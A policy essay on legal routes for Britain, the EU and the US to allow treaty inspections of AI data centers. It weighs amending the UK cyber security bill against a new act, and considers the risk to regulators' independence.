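> This Act applies to government and military sites. A minister may cover equipment or close a room to protect national security, but must offer the inspectors another way to check the same facts.

At a military data center, for example, the inspectors might count racks from a doorway and read a power meter outside the closed room. If the minister offered nothing, the other states would need an agreed response. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one. Either rule would discourage states from using security as an excuse.

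The last clause deals with the courts:

> A company may challenge an inspection at any time. The challenge does not delay the inspection, except that nobody may copy model weights until a judge has approved the copying. The court may order the return or destruction of anything the inspectors took unlawfully.

This clause reverses the British rule that an appeal suspends an ordinary assessment notice. It is fair for counting chips because the company can recover almost everything it loses. In the United States, the government would still need a warrant from a judge if a company refused consent.

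### Amending an existing law

Britain's Parliament could add these clauses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is now before it. The bill would bring data centers under the country's network security rules. It would cover sites with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own business, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The technology secretary and Ofcom would jointly regulate these sites.

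The bill has two advantages over the other British laws. It applies to the landlord, and the rules it amends already let inspectors enter at any reasonable time if they have reasonable grounds to believe that entry may help an inspection. Inspectors can also order a company to leave material undisturbed, which is close to the freeze that a treaty needs. Data center operators would have to submit a full report within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Legislators evidently think such companies can organize a formal response in that time.

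However, the thresholds are too high for the draft treaty. At the imagined site's ratio of power to chips, 1 megawatt runs about 600 chips, while the draft would make states declare anything larger than 16 H100s. The 10-megawatt threshold is the greater problem, because a lab that trained models only for its own business could own almost 6,000 chips without coming under the bill. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a banned training run in about two days.

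The bill would also be a poor disclosure gateway. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government has promised to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. An inspectorate with Chinese officials would fall outside that group. The restriction makes sense for reports about weaknesses in British networks, so Parliament would have little reason to drop it for a treaty with a different purpose.

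### The risk to the regulators

Having the ICO or Ofcom carry out treaty inspections would be cheaper than setting up a new authority. Both have lawyers who know how to draft notices and apply for warrants, and Ofcom has engineers.

But the arrangement could damage their independence. The ICO decides for itself when to use its powers, and in 2018 it chose to negotiate before going to court. Under a treaty, the government would owe other states an inspection on Thursday morning. Letting a minister order the ICO to carry it out would make the ICO less independent, but without such an order, Britain's compliance with the treaty would depend on a regulator that was free to decline. Britain's independent data protection regulator is also part of the reason the EU lets companies send personal data to Britain freely, so weakening that independence could threaten data transfers that have nothing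 to do with AI.

Companies can speak fairly openly to the ICO because, as a data protection regulator, it has no interest in their chips or research plans. A lab would say much less to officials who might return the following month with inspectors from a rival power. A treaty role would therefore probably make the ICO worse at regulating data protection.

Ofcom would be a less risky choice for data centers, because under the bill it would already share that work with a minister. Ofcom would still need separate staff and files for the treaty, or the same difficulty would arise with the online platforms and phone companies it supervises.

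### A new act

A new act avoids most of these problems because it can have its own purpose, disclosure gateway and court procedure. It can also put a minister in charge openly, as the Chemical Weapons Act does. Its main disadvantage is that the new authority would begin without experienced inspectors or court decisions on its powers.

Speed is a weak argument for amending an existing law rather than passing a new one. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the government introduced that bill on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, more than a year after its introduction. A short new act that copied tested clauses might not take longer.

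A new act can also use an existing regulator. Singapore's parliament did this in October 2026 with its Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires licenses for major data centers. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license. IMDA, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

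Britain could combine the two approaches. The cyber security law could supply a register of large data centers, with a lower threshold for AI chips. A separate treaty act could set up a small national authority that borrows engineers from Ofcom, provided they do not work on Ofcom cases about the same companies.

The EU could reasonably amend the AI Act, because the AI Office is already part of the Commission and has less independence to lose. The amendment would have to extend the power of entry to companies that rent out chips and allow findings to be shared with the inspectorate. The United States has no regulator with a general right to enter data centers, so Congress would need to write a new act, and the chemical weapons law would be the obvious starting point.
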